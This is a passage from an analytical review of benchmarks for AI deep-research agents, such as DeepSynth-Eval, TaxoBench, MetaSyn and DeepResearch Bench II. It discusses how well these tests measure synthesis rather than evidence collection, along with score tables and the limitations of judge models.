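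The papers for one task often run to more than a million words, too much for most models to read at once, so a model first summarises each paper. In the one-pass method, the tested model writes the whole survey from these summaries. In the staged method, it plans the sections, then picks the most important papers for each section, reads their full text, takes notes and writes. Finally, it polishes the whole draft.

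| Model | Method | Overall | General content | Prescribed structure | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | One pass | 28.3 | 26.4 | 36.1 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Staged | 33.3 | 34.8 | 26.2 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | One pass | 24.8 | 24.7 | 23.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | Staged | 35.5 | 37.5 | 27.5 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | One pass | 23.4 | 22.2 | 27.0 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Staged | 30.4 | 31.4 | 27.0 | 91.4 |
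| Qwen3-30B | One pass | 6.3 | 4.8 | 11.4 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | Staged | 17.3 | 17.7 | 16.0 | 90.1 |
| Original survey | – | 96.1 | 95.5 | 98.9 | 99.6 |

The reports lost most of their marks by leaving things out. Outright errors explain little of the low scores. Precision, the share of the points a report mentions that it gets right, was 85.5% for GPT-5.2 even in one pass. Poor searching can't explain the scores either, because every model had the right papers.

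The original survey's score of 96.1 mainly confirms that the judge can recognise correct points, because the checklist came from that survey. It does not measure human performance. A second expert writing a survey from the same bibliography would emphasise other things and score lower, though nobody has measured by how much.

Staged writing raised the overall score of all four models by between 5 and 11 points. Part of the gain may come from access to the full texts rather than from planning, since models writing in one pass had only summaries, which may omit details needed to pass a check. Separating the two effects would require giving a one-pass writer the same notes as a staged writer.

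GPT-5.2 gained the least, partly because it often failed at the last step. In 37 of the 96 tasks, when polishing the survey, it replaced entire sections with notes such as "Content unchanged from draft Section II". On the other 59 tasks it averaged 37.0. This is not directly comparable with its one-pass average of 28.3 over all 96 tasks, because the 59 may have been easier. The averages imply that even the incomplete surveys scored about 27, nearly as much as its complete one-pass surveys.

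GPT-5.2's score on prescribed structure, however, dropped from 36.1 when it wrote in one pass to 26.2 when it wrote in stages. Failed runs explain little of this, because the staged score was only 28.4 with them excluded. *DeepSynth-Eval* says staged writing improves adherence to structural requirements, but that holds only for the two Qwen models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 27.0. GPT-5.2's score may have dropped because a model writing one section at a time fails to keep track of a table that has to draw on the whole literature, but nobody has tested this.

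The drop matters because the structural checks are closer to synthesis than the general ones. To fill in a comparison table, a model has to look at many papers in the same terms. But the request supplies the columns and categories, and choosing these is often the hardest part. Suppose a request about the four-day week asked for the studies to be grouped by how firms joined them. A report could put all three studies in the right group and pass every check without suggesting that their results differ because firms joined in different ways. A model could therefore score high on such a test without synthesising the evidence, although a low score does show that it failed to use it.

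### Sorting papers into a hierarchy

A test can also leave the categories to the model. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses 72 highly cited surveys on language models, each with a diagram that divides the field into a hierarchy of topics. Annotators linked 3,815 cited papers to their places in these hierarchies. In one test, agents get only a survey's topic and must find the papers. In a separate test, models get the survey's papers, usually as titles and abstracts, and must build the hierarchy.

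The agents found few of the papers the experts cited. OpenAI's o3 did best of the seven, finding 20.9%, and four found less than 7%. In a later test of three newer agents, the best found 25.1%. Some of the shortfall reflects taste, since two experts would not cite exactly the same papers, and *TaxoBench* has no human score for the search task. But taste alone is unlikely to explain missing four in five of the papers that a well-regarded survey is built on.

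When given the papers, the models built flatter hierarchies than the experts did. The experts' hierarchies averaged 4.86 levels, while the models' averages ranged from 2.99 to 3.97 across 70 runs with models from two generations. The instructions don't seem to explain the difference, because two people who received the same instructions for ten of the surveys built hierarchies that averaged 4.60 and 4.70 levels, close to the experts' 4.70 on those ten.

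When the prompt set a target depth, GPT-5 reached the experts' 4.86 levels, but the hierarchy did not improve. 66.7% of its lowest categories then contained a single paper, compared with 17.0% for the experts. Its grouping of the papers also became less like theirs, with the adjusted Rand index falling from 29.0% to 14.7%. This index is the standard measure of how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of papers belongs together. It is 100% for identical groupings and averages zero for random ones. GPT-5 had added levels by splitting topics up, without finding intermediate ideas that connect them.

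#### Why the path measure hardly moved

The Rand index ignores the hierarchy above the lowest categories, so *TaxoBench* also compares paths. A paper's path is the list of category names from the top of the hierarchy down to the paper. The measure matches the names in the model's path with those in the expert's path, in order. Each matched pair costs between 0 (same meaning) and 1 (unrelated), and each name left over costs 1. If J is the total cost:

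path score = 1 / (1 + J)

Suppose the expert's path has five names and the model's has four. The leftover name adds 1 to J, so the score can't exceed 50%, however good the model's four names are. If each matched pair adds 0.4, J is 4 × 0.4 + 1 = 2.6 and the score is 28%. If the model's names improve so that each pair adds only 0.3, the score rises only to 31%.

All 16 current model configurations scored between 28.1% and 30.0%. A flat list with no organisation scored 27.5%, and the experts' category names rearranged at random scored 28.1%. The raw score is therefore almost useless for judging how well a model organises papers. Flat hierarchies pushed every model's score towards the bottom of the scale, where real differences barely change it. Unlike the Rand index, the measure is also not corrected for chance.

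To correct for depth, *TaxoBench* collapses the expert's hierarchy to the same depth as the model's before comparing them. The models' scores then rise to between 32% and 42%, and the gap between the best and the worst grows from 1.9 points to 9.5. People also organised ten of the surveys and scored higher on every one, by an average of 13.3 points (95% interval 10.7 to 16.1).

This lead is real but hard to interpret. When the researchers kept the experts' category names but assigned papers to them at random, the corrected score was 77.3%, about 35 points above the models. So the score depends mostly on using the experts' vocabulary and little on where each paper is placed. A model that grouped the papers sensibly under unusual names would score badly. On the Rand index, which ignores names, the models did better than the people. They scored 35.8% for agreement with the experts' groupings,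 while the two people scored 22.9% for agreement with each other. Memory may have helped the models somewhat, since widely cited surveys are likely to be in their training data.

The difference in depth is therefore the more reliable finding, because measuring it requires no judge and no comparison of names, and the people who did the same task did not have the problem. It suggests that models can group papers about as well as people but are worse at saying how the groups relate. That is a failure of synthesis, though of a limited kind, because a hierarchy of topics is not a conclusion about what the evidence supports.

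### Tests with a known conclusion

Before research agents existed, researchers tested whether language models reach the conclusion that a set of documents supports. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, gave models up to GPT-4 sets of film reviews or clinical trial results and checked whether the summary matched the overall verdict. The models partly succeeded, but their summaries changed too much with the order of the documents and too little with the mix of positive and negative ones.

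This design measures synthesis more directly than a checklist does, because it tests whether the conclusion changes when the evidence does. In the four-day week example, an evaluator could rewrite the trial to report a 5% gain and see whether the model's advice to the company changed. A model that gives the same advice either way is not basing it on the trial. *DeepSynth-Eval* and *TaxoBench* don't change the content of the sources, so they can't detect this.

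#### Meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies of one question under rules fixed in advance, including rules for which studies count. For *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) collected 422 meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals and used 86 as a test set. The system being tested searches a collection of 140,585 medical articles, then writes a report that lists the articles it includes and states a conclusion. The reference articles are those in the original meta-analysis that the researchers could match to the collection.

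Xie and colleagues also varied search quality while keeping the model, GPT-5.4, the same. In some runs, they put all the reference articles at the top of the search results. In others, they gave the model only the reference articles.

| System | Evidence | Reference articles the system saw | Reference articles listed in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass writing | Ordinary search | 91.7% | 48.4% |
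| One-pass writing | Reference articles first | 100% | 48.6% |
| One-pass writing | Reference articles only | 100% | 48.0% |
| GPT Researcher | Ordinary search | 72.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT Researcher | Reference articles first | 93.6% | 48.8% |

Better evidence made no difference to one-pass writing. Even when every article it was given belonged in the analysis, the model listed fewer than half of them. The other two models in the one-pass test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, did little better with ordinary search, at 51.2% and 51.0%.

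Short lists are part of the explanation. With ordinary search, the one-pass reports listed 10 to 13 articles on average, while the test set has 19.5 reference articles per analysis. But a list of 12 could have included 74.4% of the reference articles on average, so the model also left out articles that would have fit in a list of that length. Some of the omissions may be reasonable, since the model saw only titles, years and abstracts, and an abstract doesn't always show whether a study meets the rules. A report might also draw on an article without listing it.

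GPT Researcher, an agent that searches repeatedly, did benefit when the search tool put the reference articles first, with its share rising from 30.3% to 48.8%. Poor search therefore largely explains its low initial share but not the remaining gap, a distinction that a single score for the whole system would not show.

This reference counts selecting sources as collection, so these results mostly concern collection, even though the model already had the articles. A more relevant measure of synthesis is whether the report's conclusion has the same direction as the original's: positive, negative, or mixed (which includes findings of no effect). Across 12 combinations of system and search method, the conclusions matched in 51% to 62% of cases. With 86 cases, each figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the order of the systems means little. Systems that listed more of the right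 articles did not match the original's conclusion noticeably more often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro listed the most, 51.2%, and matched in 51.2% of cases, while GPT Researcher listed 30.3% and matched in 52.3%.

#### Conclusions about health

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from Cochrane reviews, which are widely regarded as the gold standard for summarising medical evidence. Each review's objective becomes a question, and its conclusions become the answer. Agents search the web for studies themselves, so the benchmark doesn't hold the evidence fixed. In the "clean room" setting, a filter keeps agents from simply copying the review by removing it from the search results, along with other pages that mention Cochrane and anything published after the review.

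A model splits both the agent's conclusion and the authors' into single facts. Precision depends on how many of the agent's facts the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions. Recall is the share of the authors' facts that the agent's conclusion includes. The final score, F1, is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers tested eight models and agents on 268 reviews published too late to be in the training data. The best agent, o3 Deep Research, had an F1 of 0.508 when it could find the review and 0.337 in the clean room, so a good part of its apparent ability to draw conclusions came from finding conclusions others had drawn. In a September 2026 update, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 in the clean room on a different set of 185 reviews. The other six recent models scored between 0.299 and 0.324.

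When the researchers submitted the reviews' own conclusions as if an agent had written them, the score was 0.95. Like the 96.1 in *DeepSynth-Eval*, this shows that the marking works, but it doesn't show how well a second team of experts would do. An agent can also lose marks without being wrong. Of the facts in o3 Deep Research's clean-room conclusions, the reviews supported 45.0% and contradicted 6.3%. The remaining 48.7% were neither, and some of these may be true but missing from the review. The contradictions are more worrying, and 73.1% of the agent's conclusions contained at least one.

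Searching added little in the clean room. GPT-5.1 scored 0.300 with search and 0.332 from memory alone, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 0.291 to 0.297 when it could search. The scores from memory may be inflated, because Cochrane updates its reviews and the models could have learned an earlier version in training. Still, an agent that finds relevant trials and reasons well from them should score higher than it does from memory, and neither model clearly did.

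Jung and colleagues read the logs of 20 randomly chosen runs to find out where the models failed. They found failures of synthesis in 18 and failures of retrieval or source selection in 6, with some logs showing both. In the synthesis failures, models claimed that a treatment works when the evidence was "very uncertain", in some cases after retrieving the Cochrane review itself. The models also reported exact effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

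This is the most direct evidence so far that agents mishandle sources they already have. But with 20 logs, the true share with synthesis failures could be from about 68% to 99%. The count of retrieval failures is probably too low, because the logs show mistakes such as relying on an old study when a better one was available, but not the studies that an agent never found. The researchers note that even the stronger models found only part of the relevant evidence.

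### Agents also collect badly

The best agent in TaxoBench found about a fifth of the relevant literature, so agents may be worse at searching than the phrase "deep searchers, not deep researchers" implies. Grok-4 Heavy met 89.3% of the checklist requirements for coverage in LiveResearchBench, but a report can address a requested point with a single adequate source, which is much easier than finding most of the relevant literature.

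For questions in their benchmark, LiveDRBench, Java and colleagues worked out the minimum set of queries needed to find the requested information, then checked how many of these each agent made. OpenAI's agent covered 66.0%, the open-source DeepResearcher 53.4%, Perplexity's 52.0% and Gemini's 46.8%. They conclude that the main bottleneck is how widely agents search. Their definition of deep research excludes the report, so the study could not have identified weak writing as the bottleneck.

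Agents that made more queries did not always cover more of the necessary ones. Gemini's agent averaged 39 queries that depended on earlier ones and 24 independent ones, while DeepResearcher averaged 5 of each and covered more of the necessary queries. An agent can evidently take many steps on one line of enquiry and never start another that it needs.

Agents may also neglect sources they are pointed to. *DeepSynth-Eval* tested commercial deep research products on 39 of its tasks and gave them the web addresses of the papers they were allowed to use. Their reports often cited only some of these papers and missed several that the checklists required. OpenAI's product scored 28.7 overall, close to GPT-5.2's one-pass score on the full set of tasks, though it did well on prescribed structure, scoring 41.8.

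The share of errors that come from searching depends on the material. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted the outcomes of runs on three sets of short-answer questions, both for a conventional agent, which opens whole pages, and for their own system, which opens only selected sections. They classed a wrong answer as a retrieval failure if no correct page appeared in any search result, a selection failure if one appeared but the agent did not open it, and a synthesis failure if the agent opened at least one and still answered wrongly.

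On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 obscure questions to be answered from about 100,000 web pages, the agents answered 31% to 35% correctly and failed at retrieval on 42.7% to 46.5%. The remaining 23% or so were failures of selection or synthesis. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions draw on Wikipedia, the agents failed at synthesis on 48.2% to 60.1% of questions. The search found a correct page about 95% of the time on these two sets, so few failures could come from retrieval.

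However, *Search, Inspect, Fetch* uses "synthesis failure" to cover much more than failures to relate sources. Most of these questions need facts from more than one page, and the paper counts it as a synthesis failure when an agent opens the first page but never finds the second, although that is a failure of collection. It also counts correct answers that are worded differently from the expected ones, because the scoring requires an exact match. The true share of reasoning errors on the Wikipedia questions is therefore lower than these figures suggest, by an unknown amount.

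Whether an agent fails at search or at reasoning thus depends partly on the test. Agents fail at search when pages are hard to find, but when a search engine returns the right page almost every time, any remaining errors must come later. A developer who tested only on BrowseComp-Plus would work on search, while one who tested only on HotpotQA would work on reasoning. An open-ended research question usually requires both, so fixing one weakness would still leave the other. In *MetaSyn*, for instance, better search closed the gap between GPT Researcher and one-pass writing, but both still left out about half of the reference articles.

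## Checking a report's analysis against expert reports and cited sources

A judge can also assess the analysis in a single report by checking whether it reaches conclusions that an expert reached on the same question. For the four-day week, the judge might require the report to attribute the 5% gain to the way firms joined the study. Both paragraphs mention the volunteers, but only the one that synthesises the results would pass.

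Such requirements are hard to write from scratch, so researchers take them from published expert reports. The content of the requirements matters more than their number, because an agent could meet all 44,102 requirements in the benchmark from Huang and colleagues just by collecting evidence.

### Requirements from a single article

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch Bench II*, built 132 research tasks from 132 expert articles, mostly literature reviews. Half the tasks are in English and half in Chinese. They chose articles whose conclusions involve substantial synthesis and don't depend on laboratory experiments, so that an agent with web access could in principle reach them.

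For each article, a language model wrote a task that the article would answer and a list of requirements for a good answer, grouped into information recall, analysis and presentation. The model then marked the article against this list. If the article met fewer than 90% of the recall or analysis requirements, the model had probably invented some of them, so it started again. People then corrected the lists, and specialists spent more than 400 hours reviewing them. The final lists contain 9,430 requirements, about 71 per task.

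Li and colleagues gave the model an example in which the task is to survey circuits that read data from memory chips. One recall requirement is to state that a certain circuit is slower because its transistors are stacked, which an agent can do by copying a line from a table. The matching analysis requirement is to explain why stacking slows the circuit and how the same design reduces errors.

Each requirement states the expected answer. For instance, a report on small cities must attribute their loss of workers to a mismatch in the structure of jobs, rather than just give some reasons for the loss. The judge therefore doesn't need to know the subject, and a plausible but invented reason fails. But a report also fails if it reaches a different conclusion from the same evidence, even if its argument is better than the expert's.

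Passing an analysis requirement also doesn't prove that the agent did the analysis, because it may have found the conclusion in somebody else's review. Li and colleagues told agents not to open the source article, but could not block access to it in commercial products. When they checked the reports for references to the article, they found a leakage rate of 13.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Deep Research and less than 5% for the other seven systems. This check misses agents that read the article without citing it, and agents were allowed to use other reviews of the same topic. As in the health benchmark by Jung and colleagues, borrowed conclusions could account for a good part of a score.

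### Scores in 2026

*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, compares the company's own research agent with three commercial products. The table shows the percentage of requirements each system met, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Meituan measured the first four systems, and the other scores come from the benchmark's official leaderboard as of 14 September 2026.

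| System | Recall | Analysis | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 46.4 | 60.7 | 83.1 | 51.4 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 44.4 | 51.2 | 81.0 | 48.2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42.0 | 52.3 | 87.0 | 47.2 |
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 41.8 | 51.3 | 84.8 | 46.7 |
| o3 Deep Research | 38.1 | 46.4 | 83.5 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 36.6 | 43.9 | 84.9 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 34.3 | 49.1 | 78.0 | 40.0 |
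| Doubao Deep Research | 32.6 | 44.1 | 71.5 | 37.4 |
| Perplexity Research | 29.2 | 36.3 | 73.4 | 33.7 |

The newer systems score higher on both recall and analysis, but the three commercial products improved only modestly on analysis. ChatGPT gained about six points over o3 Deep Research. Gemini gained 7.5 points on recall over its 2.5 Pro version but only two on analysis.

The overall score is a poor measure of analysis because about three-quarters of the requirements concern recall and fewer than a fifth concern analysis. Meeting ten percentage points more of the analysis requirements would raise a system's overall score by less than two points.

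Scores are also comparable only when they come from the same judge. Li and colleagues originally used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with people on 91.8% of requirements in a check of ten reports. Perplexity scored 44.5 on analysis with Gemini as the judge and 36.3 with GPT-5.5. Part of the drop may be because the later GPT-5.5 evaluation left out reports submitted as PDFs.

LongCat's lead of more than eight points on analysis is large, but Meituan ran the test and had an advantage over the other companies because its team had tried out design choices on subsets of this benchmark. It also trains its models on research tasks built partly from review articles, with separate requirements for facts and for analysis, much as in *DeepResearch Bench II*. The same concern applies to Deerflow+, whose developers also created the benchmark it was tested on. LongCat may not have the best overall score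 either. Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard lists a top score of 56.1% on 130 tasks, though perhaps under a different judge.

### Why analysis scores are higher than recall scores

LongCat met 60.7% of the analysis requirements and 46.4% of the recall requirements. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the two sets of requirements differ in number and difficulty. The higher analysis score therefore does not by itself refute Wang and colleagues' conclusion that agents are better at collecting than at analysing.

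An average task has about 53 recall requirements and 13 analysis requirements. LongCat therefore supplied about 25 of the 53 facts and 8 of the 13 analyses. One more fact would raise its recall score on a task by about two points, while one more analysis would raise its analysis score by about eight.

The recall requirements can also be very exact. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, about a museum scholar, dozens of them are each for one of the scholar's publications, with its year and usually its page numbers. An agent could find many relevant facts and still miss the ones this expert chose to include. One of the analysis requirements is to explain that, to strengthen their educational role, museums moved from displaying objects to interpreting them, which a model could guess from general knowledge.

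Every system that either team tested scored 7 to 17 points higher on analysis than on recall, including Tongyi Deep Research, which came last in the original test with 35.9 on analysis and 23.0 on recall. Because the gap appears in both strong and weak systems, it probably comes mostly from the requirements.

A different set of requirements reverses the order. In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), experts write the requirements for each prompt themselves. Some cover what the prompt explicitly asks for, and others cover synthesis. The Meituan team ran the same four systems on the benchmark's 101 prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

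| System | Explicit requirements | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 87.0 | 78.9 |
| ChatGPT | 83.6 | 69.1 |
| Claude | 79.6 | 70.3 |
| Gemini | 76.4 | 60.4 |

Every system here does worse on synthesis than on what the user asked for. Neither this result nor the one in *DeepResearch Bench II* establishes whether agents are better at collecting or at analysing evidence, because nobody has measured the two kinds of requirement on a common scale of difficulty. Having a second expert do the same tasks could provide that scale. If that expert met 90% of the analysis requirements and 50% of the recall requirements, LongCat's 60.7 on analysis would be a much worse result than its 46.4 on recall.

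Comparisons between systems on the same measure are safer. LongCat leads by more than eight points on both analysis in *DeepResearch Bench II* and synthesis in *ResearchRubrics*, which use different requirements and judges. The order of the three commercial products is less clear, as they are within about one point of one another on analysis in *DeepResearch Bench II*. On Meituan's internal benchmark, ChatGPT scores 66.6 for analysis, Claude 44.1 and Gemini 18.6. The two benchmarks evidently measure different things under the name "analysis".

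The results also suggest that the 2025 win rates for depth may overstate the differences between systems. In LiveResearchBench, Gemini Deep Research had lower coverage than o3 Deep Research but a far higher win rate for depth. In the original scores for *DeepResearch Bench II*, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research also scored lower than o3 Deep Research on recall (34.9 to 40.0), but it scored only slightly higher on analysis (51.9 to 49.9).

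The second gap is probably so much smaller for two reasons. First, a small but consistent advantage can produce a large gap in win rates. Second, a report graded against a list of requirements gets full credit for an analysis even if pages of description surround it, whereas the depth judges were told to mark down filler. The o3 reports may therefore contain nearly as much analysis as Gemini's, but with more filler around it. That would make "deep searcher" too harsh a description of o3, though the difference might not matter to a reader who has to hunt for the analysis.

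#### Insight scores

In RACE, the scoring method of the first *DeepResearch Bench*, the reference reports come from Gemini Deep Research in April 2025. A score above 50 for insight therefore means that the judge found more insight than in Google's reports of that time. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the insight scores are:

| System | RACE insight |
|---|---|
| cellcog-max (highest on the leaderboard) | 57.1 |
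| LongCat-DeepResearch | 56.5 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55.8 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 53.9 |
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 50.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 49.9 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (older version) | 46.7 |
| Perplexity Research | 41.3 |

These differences are larger than they look, because a score of 46.7 corresponds to about 12% fewer marks than the reference and 55.8 to about 26% more. OpenAI's reports have improved considerably on this measure, while Google's have barely changed. The judge, references and tasks are the same for old and new systems, so this is reasonable evidence of progress since 2025. It is weaker evidence about synthesis, because a model set the detailed criteria for insight and the score doesn't use any expert's conclusions.

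### Questions that many experts ask

Requirements taken from one article reflect one expert's choices. *RubricAtlas* instead looks for analyses that recur across many expert reports. It uses 3,079 Chinese financial reports that 64 institutions published between January and September 2026. It sorts them into 99 types, with a median of 30 reports each. One type, for example, covers the operations and value of oil and gas producers.

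A language model then listed the questions that each report answers and merged those that ask the same thing about different companies. The researchers generally kept a question only if at least three reports addressed it, which left 921 questions. Merging requires judgement. The first author checked 297 of the original questions and found that 77.8% fitted their merged questions, 15.2% fitted partly and 7.1% did not fit.

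For oil and gas producers, one question is which verifiable capabilities give the company an advantage over comparable firms, and whether the advantage can last. Fourteen of the 21 reports of this type address it, each about a different company. A full answer has to deliver three results:

- a named capability, with figures that a reader can check
- a comparison with named competitors on the same measures
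- the conditions that would preserve or erode the advantage

Each result has its own yes-or-no checkpoints, nine in all. The comparison scores zero if it measures the company against an industry average, which is a common substitute. This rule makes sense because a producer can have lower costs than the average and still have higher costs than its two main competitors.

Suppose each result has three checkpoints, and a report states that a producer has low extraction costs, gives the figures, compares them with the industry average, and adds one remark about how long its reserves will last. It might score as follows:

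| Required result | Checkpoints passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability with figures | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Comparison with named competitors | 1 of 3, but uses an industry average | 0% |
| Conditions for the advantage to last | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Whole question | | 44% |

The report gets credit for naming the advantage, but that credit can't make up for the missing comparison. In one long list of facts, ten extra figures about extraction costs could have hidden the gap. In practice, the rule against substitutes has little effect on the scores, because the two model judges applied it in only about 1% and 0.6% of cases.

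#### What the agents delivered

The researchers divide the questions into common ones, which most expert reports of a type address, and rarer ones, which they also screened for analytical depth. Rarer questions count double in a report's total. Ten agents wrote reports on one task per type. These are the scores of four of them, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the judge:

| Agent | Overall | Common analyses | Rarer analyses |
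|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 67.1 | 54.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.5 | 67.4 | 51.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 55.5 | 67.3 | 47.8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 49.4 | 60.9 | 41.7 |

The top three score almost the same on common analyses and differ mainly on rarer ones, so a test of only standard analyses would miss most of the difference between them. Claude's overall lead over GLM is too small to be certain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 points behind to 4.7 points ahead. The length of Claude's reports may also explain some of that lead.

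All ten agents scored 13 to 20 points lower on the rarer analyses. Experts also leave these analyses out more often, so the lower scores don't mean that the agents fall short of experts. A typical common question appears in 68% of the expert reports of its type, and a typical rarer one in 28%. With the double weighting, an average expert report that perfectly answered every question it raised would score about 43. This is a rough estimate because the researchers did not score the expert reports. It is below the scores of all ten agents with DeepSeek as the judge and close to the lowest score from the stricter second judge, GPT-6-luna.

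Agents' reports can therefore be at least as complete as a typical analyst's, but a more complete report is not necessarily better. Some of the expert reports are short reviews with a narrow purpose, and a good analyst may skip a question because it doesn't matter for the company. *RubricAtlas* describes a small test in which its first author compared 20 pairs of agents' reports and preferred one report in 13 of them. The preferred report had the higher completeness score in only eight of those 13. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 82%, so the test does not show that completeness predicts which report a reader would choose.

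Deleting the passages that answered a question usually lowered that question's score, so the scores do respond to the analyses they are meant to measure. The score did not fall for 7 of the 27 questions tested under DeepSeek and 5 under GPT-6-luna.

#### What one expert leaves out

The median expert report covers only 54% of the questions for its type. Coverage ranges from 73% for reports on individual companies to 33% for reviews of past performance. Three randomly chosen reports together cover 79% of the questions, and ten cover 96%.

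The choice of expert affects the results. When the researchers marked agents only on the questions in the report that had inspired each task, scores rose by 10.5 points on average, and about 9 of the 45 pairs of agents swapped places in the ranking. Some of the change comes from using fewer questions and a larger share of common ones, but random selections of questions with the same size and mix usually changed the ranking less.

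This is a concern for *DeepResearch Bench II*, where each task's requirements come from one article. Another expert's article on the same question might contain different analyses, and an agent that supplied those would get no credit for them. The effect partly averages out over 132 tasks, so large differences such as LongCat's lead are unlikely to disappear. Differences of one point, like those between the three commercial products, could easily change.

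### Whether the argument is sound

An agent can compare an oil producer with named competitors but choose the wrong competitors or conclude too much from the figures. The completeness score in *RubricAtlas* still gives full credit for the comparison, because it doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct. *RubricAtlas* assesses soundness separately by having both judges look for ten kinds of flaw, including missing steps in an inference, exaggerated causal claims, calculations that a reader can't check, and poor handling of conflicting evidence.

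The judges agreed well on whether an analysis was present but hardly at all on whether it was flawed. The usual measure of such agreement is Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two judges gave the same answer on 85.4% of the checkpoints. DeepSeek's answer was yes for 56% of them and GPT-6-luna's for 48%. If the answers were independent at those rates, both would be yes 26.9% of the time and both no 22.9% of the time, so the judges would agree 49.8% of the time by chance. This gives κ = (0.854 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498) = 0.71, which is usually considered good.

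Across the ten kinds of flaw, the median κ between DeepSeek and GPT-6-luna was 0.16 and the highest was 0.29. For conflicting evidence and uncertainty, the flaw closest to a failure of synthesis, κ was only 0.06. DeepSeek found this flaw in the answers to 706 of 9,196 questions and GPT-6-luna in 193, but both found it in only 41. They gave the same verdict 91.1% of the time because both usually found no flaw, and they would have agreed 90.5% of the time by chance.

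Kappa can understate agreement when a flaw is rare, because a few disagreements then lower it a lot. But the flagged answers also overlapped very little, since for a typical kind of flaw, both judges flagged only about a tenth of the answers that at least one of them flagged.

The judges may disagree because the rules leave a lot to their judgment. To mark a checkpoint, they might check whether a report names competitors, but to apply the rule against exaggerated claims, they have to decide what counts as exaggerated. Another possible reason is that DeepSeek was set to reason less when looking for flaws than when marking checkpoints. The researchers did not test either explanation.

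DeepSeek found at least one flaw in 62% to 75% of the answers and GPT-6-luna in 39% to 63%, depending on which agent wrote them. Flawed reasoning may well be common in these reports, but the judges disagree too much about where it occurs for these figures to be reliable.

The first author, a graduate student in finance, marked 300 of the checkpoints without seeing the two judge models' answers. The author agreed with 91% of the shared judgements that something was present, but only 78% of those that something was missing. The judge models may therefore overlook some analyses, which would make the agents' completeness scores too low.

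### Whether cited pages support the claims

Checking whether sources support an argument is more concrete than looking for flaws in its reasoning. The depth comparison in LiveResearchBench omits this check, so a report can win with an argument that its sources don't support.

Wang and colleagues measured citation errors separately for three systems and two types of task. A model with web access opened each cited link and checked whether the page existed, was relevant, and supported the claims attached to it. The table gives the average number of errors per report.

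| Task and system | Invalid link | Irrelevant page | Claim not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market analysis: GPT-5 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 43.8 | 65.0 |
| Market analysis: Grok-4 Deep Research | 6.3 | 6.4 | 61.5 | 74.2 |
| Market analysis: Open Deep Research | 11.9 | 11.6 | 68.4 | 91.9 |
| Wide information search: GPT-5 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 13.3 | 19.2 |
| Wide information search: Grok-4 Deep Research | 6.8 | 6.8 | 33.4 | 47.0 |
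| Wide information search: Open Deep Research | 5.0 | 5.2 | 19.7 | 29.9 |

Open Deep Research, the baseline for the depth comparison, made the most errors in market analyses, averaging 91.9 per report. An average of 68.4 of these were claims that the cited page did not support. Judges usually considered its reports deeper than those of GPT-5 alone, although GPT-5 made fewer citation errors on both types of task. Nobody has matched the errors to the depth verdicts on the same reports, so it is unclear how often a badly supported argument decided a comparison.

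If a claim cites five pages and only one supports it, the claim adds four errors to the count, so 68.4 errors can come from far fewer than 68 claims. Wang and colleagues don't report how many citations each system gave, so readers can't calculate error rates from the counts. A system that cites more has more chances to make errors, and Open Deep Research did better than GPT-5 at attaching citations to its claims. Even so, a reader who checks the sources in one of these market analyses will find many that don't support the text.

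Checks of this kind have a more basic problem with synthesis, because no single source states a synthesised conclusion. Suppose the report on the four-day week claims that the 5% gain probably reflects which firms volunteered, and cites both the volunteer study and the randomised trial. Neither study says this, so a strict judge would mark both citations as errors. A report that only repeated the two results would have no errors. An agent trained to minimise such errors would learn to repeat its sources rather than draw conclusions from them.

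A fairer check would assess the facts and the inference separately. The judge would first confirm from the cited pages that the firms in the first study volunteered and that the trial assigned firms at random, then decide whether the conclusion follows. Java and colleagues use claims with supporting sub-claims, which would suit this approach. But judging the inference is much harder to automate than checking the facts, as the disagreement between the judges in *RubricAtlas* shows.

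*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) splits each answer into statements and records, for every statement and source, whether the statement cites the source and whether the source supports it. When a cited source doesn't support a statement, these records show whether another source in the list does, meaning the agent only cited the wrong page, or whether none does. A reader who follows only the bad link can't tell which has happened.

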